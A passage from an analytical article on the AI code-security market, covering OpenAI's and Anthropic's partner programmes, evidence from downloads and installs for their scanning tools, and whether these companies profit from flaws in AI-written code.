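Many larger security firms have partnered with the AI companies. In August, OpenAI expanded the Daybreak partner programme, which brings its security models into other firms' products and services. The announcement, reprinted in the trade publication Pipeline, lists Cloudflare, Fortinet and Akamai among the partners. By 3 September, OpenAI counted more than 35 partner products and services using Daybreak models.

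Anthropic has a similar network. In April, it named CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI, Wiz and Microsoft Security among the companies building Claude Opus 4.7 into their tools. CrowdStrike and Accenture work with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them some protection if either raises its prices or starts to compete with them.

These partnerships don't refute the land-grab argument, because most of the partners aren't the firms The Next Web said were under threat. Fortinet and Akamai mainly protect networks and websites, so they lose little if a customer replaces its code scanner. Endor Labs has more to lose. It gains a place in OpenAI's product but helps make that product more useful to customers who might otherwise have relied on Endor Labs alone.

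Microsoft owns GitHub and, according to The Next Web, has released its own security model, but its security division also builds on Claude. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* lists teams at Google, Cloudflare and the finance company Ramp among those exploring continuous, automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities.

### Evidence of use

To capture much of the market through the CLI, OpenAI would need many people to use it. Its npm package had about 17,000 downloads a week in mid-August 2026, down 38.62%. If that change is from the week before, the earlier figure was about 27,700. A fall three weeks after a launch is normal, since many people try a new tool once.

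Even if all 17,000 downloads had come from different Codex users, those users would have been only about 0.34% of the five million. The real number was probably much lower, because OpenAI published 15 versions in under three weeks, and a user who installs each update adds a download each time. Automatic checks also add downloads. The invoice company, with 360 scans a month, would download the package about 83 times a week if each scan ran on a fresh machine. At that rate, about 200 similar companies could account for all 17,000 downloads.

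Downloads can also undercount use. A company may download the package once and share it internally, and the figure excludes people who scan through the Codex plugin or the cloud service. GitHub stars would be a worse measure, because people often star projects they never run.

Anthropic's install count for its plugin is no more reliable. The company's directory showed 8,580 installs in both August and November, so the counter had probably stopped updating.

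The companies that sell the hosted services report larger numbers for them. OpenAI counted 30,000 scanned codebases by June and had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September. Anthropic reported hundreds of organisations in April and thousands by October. KIberblick notes that these organisations had found over a million vulnerabilities since April, but that total doesn't show how many of them were real. Neither company has said how many customers pay or what they used before.

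In April, Anthropic quoted DoorDash's chief security officer, who said that Claude Security sends findings into DoorDash's existing workflow. Pogorelec quotes Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the compliance company Vanta, who said it had found logic flaws "that none of our other tools had caught". Anthropic had reason to choose satisfied customers, but Hunstad's remark suggests that Vanta added Claude Security to its other scanners rather than replacing them.

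Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend that arrangement, and Anthropic tells users to run its plugin alongside static analysis and dependency scanning. A company with a fixed security budget may still have to cut other spending to pay for the tokens, so established vendors could lose revenue even if no customer planned to drop them. They could also gain revenue if AI scanners lead companies to spend more on security overall.

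The September expansion of the cloud service, which Daws reported, fits the land-grab argument better than the CLI's downloads do, because an always-on service is harder to abandon than a command that somebody has to type. The expansion and Defense Factory in November suggest that OpenAI sees hosted scanning and repair as its main security business, and the CLI as one way to bring customers to it.

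OpenAI has entered the market with a large potential audience and a growing set of products, but there is no public evidence yet that it has taken a substantial share from Snyk, Semgrep, Veracode or GitHub. Contract renewals would be better evidence than downloads, and many companies renew only once a year.

### Whether AI companies are selling a cure for their own risks

The Next Web also accused OpenAI of "selling the cure" for a problem its own growth helps create. AI agents write more code than people can check, some of that code has flaws, and AI makes it easier for attackers to find and exploit them. The article pointed out that OpenAI's own models had been involved in two security incidents that July.

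The way scans are billed gives the accusation some support. If the invoice company asks Codex to write the download page and Codex leaves out the ownership check, the company pays for the tokens used to write the page, then for the scan that finds the flaw, and then for the patch. OpenAI earns more than if Codex had written the page correctly. Anthropic has the same incentive, since it sells both Claude Code and Claude Security.

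It doesn't follow that either company lets its coding agents write poor code on purpose. Customers can switch agents fairly easily, and a reputation for insecure code would cost OpenAI far more than it could earn from extra scans. Anthropic also offers a security guidance plugin that checks code while Claude is writing it, which can leave fewer flaws for later scans to find. Cyber Security News describes how teams can add their own rules to the plugin. The invoice company, for example, could require every route that returns an invoice to check the owner.

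The companies' main reply is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic conceded in February that skills that help defenders could also help attackers, but argued that defenders who move quickly can find and patch the same weaknesses first. OpenAI made much the same case when it launched Trusted Access. Withdrawing Codex Security would take a scanner away from the invoice company while attackers could still use open-weight models.

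OpenAI says that in a recent effort, more than 250 people used its latest security models to find and fix vulnerabilities across the company, some of them in software already in use.

This reply is a good argument for making such scanners available, but it doesn't justify any particular price or answer the complaint about flawed AI-written code. Subsidies partly answer that complaint. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in support for defenders. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, on top of $4 million in earlier donations, and that it began offering maintainers free scans in October.

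Credits can help volunteer maintainers and also win business for the company that gives them. They probably cost the company less than their face value, and people who build their security work around free scans may become paying customers.

A customer worried about the conflict of interest can use one company's model to scan code written by another company's model. This also has a technical advantage, because a model that omitted the ownership check when writing the page may fail to detect that it is missing when scanning.
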